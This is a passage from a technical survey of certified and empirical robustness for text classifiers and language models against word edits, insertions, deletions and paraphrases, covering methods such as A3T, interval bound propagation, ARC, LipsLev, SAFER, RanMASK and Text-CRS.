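Training on replaced words lowered accuracy on insertions by about six points compared with the baseline. Joshi and He suggest that a model trained on only one kind of edit relies on the clues which that edit changes and uses other clues less. Phrase replacements, such as "saw" to "had just met", transferred best, perhaps because they are more varied and can change the length of the text.

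The training did not always do harm. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words raised accuracy on insertions from 57.1% to 66.8%. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to about five points on the entailment task. These models were learning when to change their answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about paraphrases, where the answer should stay the same.

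Edits that change the length of a text can be especially useful in training. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained translation models on German sentences with random character edits, then tested them on text with real spelling mistakes. Without the edits, the BLEU score, which measures word overlap, was 12.5. Training on deletions raised it to 17.4, insertions to 15.0 and swaps to 14.0, while substitutions lowered it to 12.0. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that insertions and deletions help because they change the distances between characters, so the model learns to handle characters in unexpected places.

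Training on all four edits raised the score to 23.3, but part of the gain may come from altering 40% of the words instead of 10%. The same training had little effect on translations of Reddit posts, which differ from standard text more in style and vocabulary than in spelling.

Some evidence also suggests that training on one kind of attack can help against others. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) presents a model that rewrites attacked text before it reaches a classifier. The model was trained only on TextFooler's synonym replacements but also helped against character-level attacks. It helped less against BAE's word replacements, possibly because BAE uses BERT to select them. Protection can therefore depend on how an attack selects words as well as on the kind of edit it makes.

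### A3T: combining search with a bound

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the user define which changes a model should withstand. Their method, A3T, takes a specification

S = { (T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ) },

where Tᵢ is a transformation and δᵢ is the maximum number of times it may apply. Each transformation has two parts: a pattern that finds pieces of text, and a function that lists what may replace them. A specification that deletes up to two stop words (very common words) and replaces up to one word with a synonym is

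S = { (DeleteStop, 2), (Synonym, 1) }.

DeleteStop deletes "and", "the", "a", "to" and "of". Synonym replaces a word with a listed synonym. Suppose the only synonyms listed are "panel" for "committee" and "refused" for "rejected". The example sentence contains "the" twice, which gives four choices: delete neither, the first, the second or both. Synonym gives three choices: replace neither word, only "committee" or only "rejected". The specification therefore allows 4 × 3 = 12 texts. The shortest have eight words, such as "Panel rejected proposal because it cost too much."

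A3T handles the two transformations differently during training:

1. It searches the versions with deleted stop words and keeps the two with the highest loss.
2. For each of these, it calculates a region of embeddings that contains every permitted synonym replacement.
3. It calculates an upper bound on the loss anywhere in that region, and trains the model to reduce the larger of the two bounds.

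To build the region, let x be the array of embeddings for a text and xᵢ the array after one permitted replacement. A3T takes x and the points

vᵢ = x + δ(xᵢ − x)

as corners and includes everything between them. With δ = 1, the corners are simply the texts with one replacement. A larger δ stretches the region so that it also contains texts with several replacements. The subtraction requires arrays of the same size, so this bound covers only changes that preserve length. A3T therefore searches for bad deletions first and calculates each bound on a text whose length is already fixed.

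Zhang and colleagues tested the method on film review sentences, allowing up to two uses of each transformation. The table shows exhaustive accuracy, the percentage of sentences for which the model classifies every permitted version correctly.

| Permitted changes | Ordinary training | Random copies | HotFlip copies | A3T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete stop words, replace synonyms | 64.4 | 66.0 | 68.3 | 71.2 |
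| Duplicate words, replace synonyms | 47.9 | 49.7 | 56.0 | 62.7 |
| All three | 42.4 | 46.2 | 51.0 | 59.8 |

A3T did best each time, but accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 82.4% to between 77.7% and 79.9%. The exhaustive test also found failures that the HotFlip attack missed. The A3T model trained on duplications and synonyms was 70.7% accurate under HotFlip, eight points higher than in the exhaustive test.

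Some of the protection extended beyond the number of changes allowed in training. When the permitted number of edits rose from one to four, exhaustive accuracy fell by only 1.1 points for deleted stop words, but by 11.4 points for duplicated words. These tests changed the number of edits but not the type, so they don't show whether a model trained on deletions is robust to insertions.

Exhaustive tests are practical only for small specifications. Deleting up to four stop words and substituting up to two synonyms produces at most 68,002 versions of a 56-word text, but deleting up to four characters and substituting one produces about 20 billion versions of a 300-character text. Users must also decide which transformations to search and which to bound. The bound doesn't work for recurrent networks, which process text in sequence, but a later certificate for recurrent networks called LSTMs uses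 the same transformation language.

The language can express reordering only awkwardly. A rule that moves the because-clause to the front has to match the whole example sentence, and since matches can't overlap, no synonym replacement could then apply to the same sentence.

### Which changes are easiest to train against?

The study by Zhang and colleagues that counted shuffled words as noise offers a way to predict how much augmentation will help. It tested eight changes: doubled punctuation, keyboard typos, shuffled words, random capitals, abbreviations, altered spacing, lookalike letters, and "leet" spelling, which replaces letters with digits. For each change, the researchers measured how easily a model learns to recognise it:

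1. Give every text a random label, 0 or 1, so that the original content can't predict the label.
2. Apply the change to some of the texts labelled 1, and train the model to predict the labels.
3. Compare the model's accuracy on test texts labelled 1 with and without the change.

The difference in accuracy is the change's "learnability". The researchers repeated this with different shares of the texts altered, from 0.1% to 100%, and combined the results. They then trained models on the real labels and measured how much each change reduced accuracy and how much accuracy recovered after training on altered copies. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and an older recurrent network.

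| Dataset | Correlation of learnability with robustness | Correlation of learnability with gain from augmentation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB film reviews | −0.643 | 0.756 |
| Yelp reviews | −0.821 | 0.846 |
| Quora question pairs | −0.695 | 0.750 |

The more easily a model learned to recognise a change to the text, the more that change reduced its accuracy when it hadn't trained on it, and the more augmentation helped. The greater benefit from augmentation is partly expected, because a larger drop leaves more accuracy to recover. The researchers argue that this isn't the whole explanation, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that learnability causes the lack of robustness.

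The result may not apply to good paraphrases, because the method needs changes that leave a recognisable trace. The researchers left doubled punctuation out of the Yelp analysis because reviewers already write "!!". A well-written passive sentence also looks like ordinary writing, so a model may have no trace to detect.

### Training language models on paraphrases

The simplest approach is to train a language model on several wordings of each instruction. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, did this with four models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 with unseen tasks. Training on varied instructions raised Llama 3.2 1B's ROUGE-L score with the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. But across the methods they tested, the gap between the best and worst wordings was still 40% to 57% of performance.

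More elaborate methods rarely did better. One penalised the model for giving different outputs to equivalent prompts, and another brought their internal representations closer together. Each could work as intended on the training tasks, but the improvement largely disappeared on new ones. The most reliable method for the smaller models was to use only one wording in each training batch. Different wordings pushed 57% to 64% of the parameters in conflicting directions, so mixing them in a batch partly cancelled the updates.

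Yu and colleagues trained their error-seeking paraphraser, Hallucination-R1, on about 7,000 questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset that the small language model Qwen2.5-3B had answered correctly. The paraphraser started as a second copy of Qwen2.5-3B. It wrote a group of paraphrases for each question, and reinforcement learning favoured those with higher rewards.

In the first stage, a paraphrase earned 1 + D if DeepSeek-V3, acting as judge, found that it kept the meaning, and 0 otherwise. D ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for paraphrases that differ more from the rest of the group. In the second stage, the reward was

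R = 1 + D + H if the meaning is the same and H > 0, and R = 0 otherwise.

H is 2 if the question-answering model's answer is wrong, 1 if it partly matches the correct answer, and 0 if it is right. An abbreviated form of the correct answer counts as a partial match, so the paraphraser can earn a reward without causing a real error.

The second stage made the paraphraser more effective. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one paraphrase per question made Llama 3.1 8B wrong on 55.1% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, up from 39.3% after the first stage and 34.0% without training. But against Qwen2.5-7B, single paraphrases from DeepSeek-V3, a larger model without this training, caused errors on 50.8% of questions, compared with 45.5% for Hallucination-R1.

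Some of these errors may come from faulty paraphrases. In a sample of 100 questions, human annotators accepted 83% of Hallucination-R1's first paraphrases, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of those in the full set. The overall rates are close, but the paraphrases that caused errors may have been faulty more often than the rest.

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on the paraphrases, each paired with the correct answer. They then tested the model on up to eight new paraphrases per question, written by several models. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after training.

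| Questions and paraphraser | Average over paraphrases | All paraphrases right | At least one right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQuestions, Hallucination-R1 | 21.2 → 26.4 | 6.1 → 16.9 | 38.3 → 35.4 |
| SimpleQuestions, DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6 → 26.3 | 5.7 → 18.3 | 42.0 → 36.0 |
| PopQA, Hallucination-R1 | 14.3 → 17.0 | 3.8 → 8.1 | 24.3 → 23.0 |
| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 → 17.9 | 6.1 → 10.6 | 26.5 → 24.5 |

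Training mainly made the answers more consistent. The share of questions the model answered correctly in every wording rose a lot, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell slightly. The gains extended to another paraphraser and to PopQA, a different set of factual questions. However, the model was not compared with one trained on the original questions or on ordinary paraphrases, so it is unclear how much the search for difficult wordings contributed. Even after training, the model answered every version correctly for fewer than half of the SimpleQuestions items that it could answer in at least one of Hallucination-R1's wordings.

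### No assurance beyond the training examples

Training on altered texts doesn't ensure that a model is robust to changes the training didn't sample. Even for one type of change, the sample can be far too small. Jia and colleagues trained a film review classifier on copies of reviews with random word replacements. Under attack, it did better than an ordinary classifier, whose accuracy fell to 8%, but it still misclassified most reviews. The copies could include only a tiny fraction of the versions the attack allowed.

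Some methods for certifying robustness to insertions and deletions also train on randomly shortened text, but their guarantee comes from a proof rather than the training.

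## Deterministic guarantees, from word replacement to edit distance

Training on altered texts can't by itself rule out every failure, so a guarantee needs a proof. The earliest proofs for neural text classifiers covered only replaced words or characters. Later ones also cover some insertions and deletions, and one covers all edits up to a given edit distance, though only for small models.

### Carrying a box through a network

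Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network with a range that is certain to contain it. Jia and colleagues begin with their lists of permitted words. At word position i, the range for coordinate j of the embedding runs from the smallest to the largest value among the permitted words:

ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(x, i).

The ranges at one position form a box that contains the embedding of every word permitted there. The method then computes, layer by layer, how small and how large each number in the network can become. A weighted sum is largest when every number with a positive weight is at the top of its range and every number with a negative weight is at the bottom. The method applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0, to each end of a range separately. When two ranges are multiplied, the smallest and largest results are among the four products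 of their ends.

Suppose an attacker may replace "rejected" with "refused" or "declined", and each embedding has only two numbers, v₁ and v₂. A small layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(2v₁ − v₂) and h₂ = ReLU(2v₂ − v₁),

and the classifier answers "yes" if h₁ − h₂ is positive.

| | v₁ | v₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rejected | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| refused | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
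| declined | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Box | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.8 |

The score can't fall below 0.3, so the answer is "yes" for all three words. The lowest real score is 0.6. The bound is lower because the box also contains points that are not the embedding of any permitted word, such as (0.6, 0.5). If the final score were h₁ − 2h₂, the three words would score 1.8, 0.7 and 0.4, but the lower bound would be −0.1. The method would then fail to certify the answer, even though no permitted word can change it.

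When several words have substitutes, each position gets its own box, and one calculation covers all the combinations, whether there are nine or 10³¹. However, the ranges get looser with every layer. Jia and colleagues could certify only 0.1% of film reviews for a conventionally trained convolutional network.

They therefore trained networks to have tight bounds, by minimising

(1 − κ) × (loss on the original text) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over the box).

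The boxes start as single points and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points. The network also learns to rearrange the word embeddings so that boxes fit them more closely, and without this step no convolutional network exceeded 52.2%. With both techniques, the share of reviews certified as correct rose to 74.2% for the convolutional network and 63.0% for a recurrent one. This training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Computing 1,000 certificates took five seconds, while attacking the same reviews took more than three hours.

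### Limiting the number of replacements

Jia and colleagues' boxes let the attacker replace every word at once. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), instead allows at most δ replacements of words or characters. (This is not the group behind *CERT-ED*.) A box around the embeddings can't express this limit, because it would also contain texts in which every symbol has changed.

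They solve this with the stretched region that A3T later adopted. They run its corners through the first layer, record the lowest and highest value of each output, and use ordinary boxes for the remaining layers.

They tested the method with up to three keyboard typos in sentences from film reviews. A sentence had at most 1,436,026 versions, few enough to test them all. The table shows the percentage of sentences that models classified correctly.

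| Training | Unaltered | Under the HotFlip attack | Every permitted version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial, with HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| With interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Testing with HotFlip made the model trained against it look much more robust than it was. This did not happen with the model trained with interval bounds, although that model was less accurate on unaltered sentences.

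The certificates can miss many sentences on which a model is robust. In a test with up to three synonyms, one of these models classified every version correctly for 76.5% of sentences, but its certificates covered only 44.5%. Embeddings that place synonyms close together make the region smaller and the bounds tighter. Huang and colleagues used only shallow networks and expected the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

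### Why an inserted word has no place in the box

The box for the ten-word example sentence has ten rows, so the eleven-word version with "So" can't lie inside it. If a filler token pads the original to eleven, each row must contain the two tokens that share a position, such as "the" and "so" in the first row. The rows of a box vary independently, so this one contains 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, only two of which are the intended sentences.

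That is the effect of inserting one particular word in one particular place. If any word may go into any gap, every row has to span the whole vocabulary, and the box contains every text of that length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that unrestricted character replacement causes the same problem.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted Huang and colleagues' method to compare it with their own. They applied it to classifiers that add up their results over all positions, since the sum has the same size for any length of text. They ran every text one edit away through the first part of the network and drew the box around the sums. There can be up to 33,742 such texts for one film review sentence and 85,686 for one news item, and this process takes about as long as testing each text outright. Stretching the region to allow a second edit works for replacements but not for insertions and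 deletions, so the adapted method handles only one edit.

*NLP Verification* (2024) instead represents the whole sentence as one list of numbers, which has the same size however long the sentence is. It draws a box around the original sentence and a sample of its rewordings, which can be longer than the original. The guarantee applies to every point in the box, but a paraphrase that wasn't sampled may fall outside it. Testers can't use a rule or an edit budget to tell which texts the guarantee covers.

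### Carrying sets of states through a recurrent network

An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes one word at a time. After each word it updates a list of numbers called its state,

hᵢ = LSTM(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

and the classifier gives its answer from the last state. Because the state always has the same size, an extra word only means one more update.

*Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) uses this property in a method called ARC. As in A3T, the user lists rules and sets how many times each may apply. Rule k replaces sₖ adjacent words with tₖ words. A deletion rule has s = 1 and t = 0, and a duplication rule has s = 1 and t = 2.

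ARC keeps track of every state the network could be in. Let H(S, i, j) be the set of possible states after the network has processed i words made from the first j original words, where S records how many times each rule has applied. The last piece of the altered text is either the unchanged word xⱼ or the output of a rule, so

H(S, i, j) = { LSTM(xⱼ, h) : h ∈ H(S, i − 1, j − 1) } ∪ ⋃ₖ { LSTM(z, h) : z ∈ fₖ, h ∈ H(S − k, i − tₖ, j − sₖ) }.

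Here fₖ lists what rule k may put in place of the last sₖ original words, and S − k means S with one fewer use of rule k. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Start with the network's initial state, before any words.
2. Go through the original text word by word, and compute the set for each combination of rule uses from earlier sets.
3. Replace each set with the smallest box that contains it, and use interval bounds for the next update.
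4. At the end, merge the boxes for all permitted combinations and calculate the range of the classifier's scores.

Suppose the only rule deletes "the", at most once. After "The committee rejected", ARC has a no-deletion box for "the committee rejected" and a one-deletion box for "committee rejected". The next word is "the". With exactly one deletion, the text so far is either "committee rejected the" or "the committee rejected". ARC gets the first state by updating the one-deletion box with "the", and the second by leaving the no-deletion box unchanged. It then merges these two results into a new one-deletion box, so it never has to list all the complete sentences.

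Merging keeps the number of boxes small but loosens the bounds. If a number in the state lies between 1 and 2 in one box and between 10 and 12 in the other, the merged range runs from 1 to 12. The number of updates grows in proportion to the length of the text, the number of rules and the product of their limits.

Zhang and colleagues tested ARC on film review sentences, with each rule applying up to twice. The table gives percentages of sentences.

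| Permitted changes | Training | Unaltered, correct | Every version correct | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete stop words, replace synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 68.9 | 4.6 |
| | ARC | 82.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Duplicate words, replace synonyms | Ordinary | 84.6 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
| | ARC | 80.2 | 64.0 | 55.4 |
| Delete stop words, duplicate words | Ordinary | 84.6 | 65.2 | 1.2 |
| | ARC | 82.6 | 74.6 | 69.4 |

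Training with ARC's bounds made the networks more robust and, above all, easier to certify. Adversarial training with HotFlip also improved robustness, but at most 4.3% of sentences could be certified for those models. For the ARC-trained networks, the certified share fell from 63.7% to 41.7% when the limits on duplications and synonym substitutions rose from one each to five each. At the higher limits, one sentence could have about ten billion versions, yet certifying the whole test set took only a few minutes.

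The set of rules closest to ordinary paraphrase came from phrases common in film reviews. It swaps "this is" and "it's", as well as phrases such as "the movie" and "this film", shortens "one of the most" to "the most", doubles a question or exclamation mark, and replaces up to two words with synonyms. ARC certified 74.2% of sentences against all these changes together.

Rules let a user permit the insertion of "so" but not of "not", which an edit budget can't do. But the guarantee covers only what the user has listed. The paper describes its transformations as arbitrary, but they are limited to what the rule language can express. A rule that allows inserting any word before any other would need a box spanning the whole vocabulary, which would probably make the bounds useless. Moving a clause is as awkward as it is in A3T. An appendix mentions a rule for swapping neighbouring words, but the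 experiments covered only deletions, duplications, synonyms and the film review phrases.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, extend interval bounds to an unlimited amount of added text, though of a very narrow kind. They studied small recurrent models, including versions of Mamba, in which each number in the state changes by the rule

h ← a·h + u, with a between 0 and 1.

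If a is 0.5 and u lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a state that starts at 0 approaches the range from 1.8 to 2.2 and never exceeds 2.2. A single range from 0 to 2.2 therefore covers sequences of every length.

Xie and Alanwar trained models for such certificates and put any number of copies of a neutral token in front of film reviews. The certificate covered 85.5% of 200 reviews for Mamba and 75.7% for a simpler design, even when words in the review could be replaced with synonyms. It covered no reviews when the added text could use eight different tokens.

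### What it means to cover an insertion

Published comparisons disagree about which changes interval methods cover. A table in *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists four deterministic methods, including the interval method of Jia and colleagues, as covering substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. But the paper's text describes certified defences against reordering, insertion and deletion as unexplored. Abad Rocamora and colleagues write that interval methods cannot verify insertions or deletions because the input length is fixed, and Jia and colleagues listed both as future work.

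The ticks in the table probably reflect how Text-CRS represents texts. It pads or cuts every text to a fixed length n and treats each operation as a change to an array with n rows. An interval method can certify any change that keeps the array inside the box, whatever caused it. In that sense it can cover "So", provided each row of the box contains the word that shifts into it.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the guarantee hold for every text within a given number of edits. This is more useful to a tester. The table in *Text-CRS* lists no certified radius for any of the four methods. Xie and Alanwar likewise describe existing certificates for word replacement and for transformers as limited to inputs of a given length.

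### Bounding the effect of one edit

LipsLev, the method that Abad Rocamora and colleagues propose, doesn't enclose the edited texts at all. It calculates how much one edit can change the classifier's scores. Let the margin g(x) be the score of the predicted label minus the score of a rival label. If one edit changes the margin by at most G, then k edits change it by at most kG, and the certified radius is

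⌊g(x) / G⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two labels, the radius is the smallest value over all rivals. A margin of 4 and a bound of 1.5 give 4/1.5 ≈ 2.67, so the certificate covers two edits.

The difficulty is finding G. Inside the network, a text becomes a sequence of vectors, and ordinary edit distance is a poor measure there because it counts a tiny change to a vector as a full substitution. LipsLev uses the ERP distance, which follows the same recursion but charges each edit by its size:

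d(A, B) = min{ d(A′, B) + ‖a₁‖, d(A, B′) + ‖b₁‖, d(A′, B′) + ‖a₁ − b₁‖ }.

The sequences A and B start with the vectors a₁ and b₁, and A′ and B′ are the same sequences without those first vectors. The three options are deleting a₁, inserting b₁, and changing a₁ into b₁. If one sequence is empty, the distance is the total size of the vectors in the other. The size ‖·‖ depends on a setting p, and p = 2 gives the ordinary length of a vector.

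The ERP distance between the sequences of single numbers (5, 1) and (2, 5, 1) is 2, the penalty for inserting the 2. Comparing them position by position, with a 0 added to the end of the shorter one, gives 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. The ERP distance therefore handles a shift in position as edit distance does.

LipsLev applies to convolutional classifiers that add up their results over all positions. It bounds how much each part of the network can increase the distance:

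- **Embeddings.** One edit creates a distance of at most M(E), which is either the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger.
- **Convolution.** A layer that looks at q neighbouring vectors multiplies the distance by at most M(K) = ‖K₁‖ + … + ‖K_q‖, where K₁ to K_q are its weights for the q places.
- **ReLU and addition.** Neither step increases the distance.
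- **Final scores.** With p = 2, the last layer multiplies it by at most ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖, the distance between the weights for the two labels.

G is the product of these bounds. If M(E) is 2, M(K) is 1.5 and the last factor is 0.5, then G is 1.5, as in the example above.

In a normally trained network, G is far too large to be useful. It averaged 129 on film review sentences with p = 2, and LipsLev certified none of them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by that layer's bound during training, which keeps G at or below 1.

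Each of their edits is to a single character. For each dataset, the table gives percentages at the value of p with the highest accuracy. "Exhaustive" means testing every text one edit away, and "interval" is their adaptation of Huang and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Unaltered | Exhaustive, one edit | Interval, one edit | LipsLev, one edit | LipsLev, two edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
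| AG-News, p = 2 | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 film review sentences, p = 2 | 69.95 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 | 0.73 |
| Fake-News, p = ∞ | 100.00 | 86.67 | 85.33 | 85.33 | 68.67 |
| IMDB film reviews, p = ∞ | 74.57 | 67.43 | 61.50 | 31.37 | 5.90 |

On AG-News, the classifier withstood any single edit on 62.07% of news items, and the certificate missed more than a third of these robust cases. On full film reviews, the interval method certified almost twice as many reviews as LipsLev at one edit, but it can't certify robustness to two edits.

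LipsLev's main advantage is speed, since it runs the classifier only once per text. On AG-News with p = 2, it took 0.0097 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for exhaustive testing and 32 for the interval method. Across all settings, the published times make it roughly 900 to 165,000 times as fast as these alternatives, which is a smaller gain than the four to seven orders of magnitude the paper states.

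Limiting G sharply reduces accuracy. On a validation set of SST-2 sentences with p = 2, ordinary training reached 87.2% accuracy with nothing certified. Keeping G at or below 1 reduced accuracy to 66.6%, with 7.2% certified at one edit. Always giving the same label would score 55.7%. The researchers also tried adding a penalty for a large G instead of dividing by the bounds. With p = ∞ and a strong penalty, accuracy was 56.2% and certified accuracy 55.7%, because the classifier gave nearly every sentence the same label. A high certified accuracy therefore means little unless the classifier also clearly outperforms a constant answer.

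A radius of one or two characters covers few paraphrases. It is enough to change "street" to "streets" or "does not" to "doesn't", but inserting "so" and a space takes three edits, and inserting "not" and a space takes four. Most synonym substitutions take even more. The certified radii were largest on Fake-News, where the texts are long. On 1,000 articles with p = 1, accuracy was 95.90%, and certified accuracy was 88.93% at one edit, 38.50% at four and 4.27% at ten.

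The same proof works in principle if each token is a whole word, which makes inserting "so" one edit. The bound would then have to cover the most influential word in the vocabulary, which for film reviews might be "not".

### Why LipsLev doesn't extend to language models

LipsLev assigns one embedding to each character, whereas most language models first group characters into tokens. Changing one letter can turn one token into three, so a guarantee against character edits for these models would need a bound on how much one edit can change the tokeniser's output. Abad Rocamora and colleagues name this as an open problem. Removing the tokeniser isn't an easy solution, because transformers do poorly on some classification tasks when their input is single characters.

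Attention is a second obstacle, because LipsLev multiplies one fixed bound per layer and standard attention has no such bound. It computes its weights from products of the input vectors, so its sensitivity can grow without limit as those vectors get larger. Image researchers have either redesigned transformers to restore a bound or calculated one that holds only near a given input. Both methods measure distance between arrays of the same size, and extending them to edit distance is not straightforward.

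Certificates for transformers exist for inputs of fixed length. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) describes the first, whose bounds are much tighter than those from interval propagation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list it among the methods that handle only replacements.

Depth is a problem even in networks without attention. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues went from one convolutional layer to four, both ordinary and certified accuracy fell. They suspect that the constraint on each layer weakens the training signal as it passes back through the network. Randomised certificates avoid these obstacles by using only the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text, but they hold only with a stated probability.

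## Randomised guarantees for inputs of fixed size

Randomised smoothing builds a new, smoothed classifier from an existing one, called the base classifier. For each input, the smoothed classifier runs the base classifier on many randomly altered copies of the text and returns the most frequent answer. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier's answers, not those of the base classifier. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues call randomised smoothing a leading approach because it works with large models and can certify fairly large changes.

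The guarantee relies on similar texts producing mostly the same copies. Let p_c(x) be the probability that the base classifier answers c on a random copy of x. Suppose a changed text x′ produces the same copies as x, except for a share q. Even if the base classifier behaves in the worst possible way on that share, each score can differ by at most q between the two texts. The leading answer y can lose q and its closest rival b can gain q, so the smoothed classifier gives both texts the same answer if

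p_y(x) − p_b(x) > 2q.

If 80% of the copies of a sentence produce "yes" and 20% produce "no", the lead is 0.6, so the guarantee covers every text for which q is below 0.3. There are usually too many possible copies to try, so the program estimates the scores from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds only with a stated probability.

### Random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) applied this idea to synonyms. Each word has a list of synonyms that the attacker may use and a second list of replacements that the program may use. To make a copy, the program replaces each word independently with a random entry from its second list. Every entry is equally likely, and the original word is one of them.

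If an attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the program draws from the synonym's list instead. The important quantity is therefore the overlap between the two lists, as a share of their length. Let q₁, …, q_R be the smallest overlaps for the R words that an attacker would do best to replace. Then

q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R.

If the attacker can replace only "committee" and "rejected" in the example sentence, and the overlap is 0.9 for each, then q is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, and the correct answer has to lead by more than 0.38. With seven such words, q would be 0.52, and no lead would be large enough. A long review can therefore be certified against the replacement of every word only if most of its words have an overlap of 1 or very close to it.

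Ye and colleagues arrange this by grouping words connected by a chain of synonyms. If a group has at most 100 words, every word in it uses the whole group as its list, so replacing one with another does not affect the copies. In larger groups, each word uses the 100 nearest words. Longer lists overlap more but make the copies harder to classify. For a convolutional network on film reviews, lists of up to 20 words gave 88.5% ordinary accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy. Lists of up to 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%, and lists of up to 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

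The same kind of network reached 79.7% with the interval method of Jia and colleagues, so random synonyms were only slightly better there. The main advantage of random synonyms is that they also work with BERT, where certified accuracy was 87.35% even if the attacker could replace every word. Each certificate used 5,000 copies and held with 99% confidence. With two labels, allowing for sampling error raises the required lead by about 0.05.

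### Random masking

SAFER's guarantee doesn't cover typos or synonyms missing from the attacker's list. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, a method that needs no list. It replaces randomly chosen words with mask tokens in copies of the input. If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to a copy of the original text with the same positions masked, whatever the attacker wrote.

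Suppose a text has h words, of which k stay visible, and the attacker changes d words. The probability that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(h, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of h. Zeng and colleagues prove that the attacker can lower the correct answer's score by at most βΔ. Here β is the probability that the base classifier answers correctly on a copy of the original that shows at least one of the d words. The smoothed classifier's answer is safe if

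p_y − βΔ > 0.5.

For the ten-word example sentence with two visible words, changing two words gives Δ = 1 − 28/45 ≈ 0.38. Suppose 82% of the copies produce "yes". The cautious choice, β = 1, leaves 0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44, so the sentence gets no certificate. Zeng and colleagues instead set β equal to the score, 0.82, which leaves 0.51, so the sentence gets a certificate.

This shortcut is doubtful. Zeng and colleagues support it with a test in which β and the score were very close, but they chose the changed positions at random, whereas an attacker would choose the positions that matter most. If these are "because" and "cost", copies that show one of them probably produce "yes" more often than the average copy. In the example, a β above 0.85 would remove the certificate. The method's stated 95% confidence covers sampling error but not this approximation.

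The table shows how accuracy and the certified radius, measured in words, changed with the share of words masked. The base classifier was RoBERTa.

| Texts | Words masked | Accuracy | Median certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News items | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| News items | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| Film review sentences | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| Film review sentences | 70% | 83.3% | 2 |
| Film review sentences | 90% | 49.6% | None |

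Heavy masking works for news because many words in a news item indicate its topic, but in a sentence from a film review it usually hides the one word, such as "love", that shows whether the review is positive or negative.

RanMASK also made attacks less successful in practice. TextFooler reduced an ordinary RoBERTa news classifier to 15.8% accuracy, but the smoothed classifier kept 55.1% when it counted votes and 42.7% when it averaged the base classifier's scores. Zeng and colleagues note that vote counts can mislead attacks that use scores to guide their search, so masking alone does not explain the improvement. *RobustMask* (2025) adapts the method to models that rank texts.

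### Why one inserted word falls outside both guarantees

SAFER and RanMASK measure changes by Hamming distance and keep the length of the text. Every copy of the ten-word sentence therefore has ten tokens, and every copy of the version with "So" in front has eleven. The two texts share no copies, so q is 1 and the bound does not limit how much the scores can change.

Adding a filler token to the original doesn't help, because all eleven positions still differ. Masking "So" doesn't help either, since the mask token still takes up a position. The smoothed classifier may well answer correctly, but neither proof can guarantee it.

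### Text-CRS: embeddings and positions

In *Text-CRS*, Zhang and colleagues try to cover insertion, deletion and reordering while keeping the input size fixed. They represent a text padded to n places as a list of embeddings and a permutation that assigns each embedding to a place.

Deleting a word replaces its embedding with filler, which the permutation moves to the end. Inserting a word overwrites the last entry in the list, and the permutation moves the new word into position. If the text already fills all n places, the insertion overwrites the text's last word. Each operation has its own kind of noise and its own limits.

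| Operation | Random changes to each copy | What the guarantee limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Substitution | Replace words with synonyms, favouring the closest | Sum of the synonyms' ranks |
| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | Total number of places moved |
| Insertion | Add Gaussian noise to the embeddings and shuffle the whole text | Change in the embeddings, and total number of places moved |
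| Deletion | Turn each word into filler with a fixed probability and shuffle the whole text | Number of deleted words, and total number of places moved |

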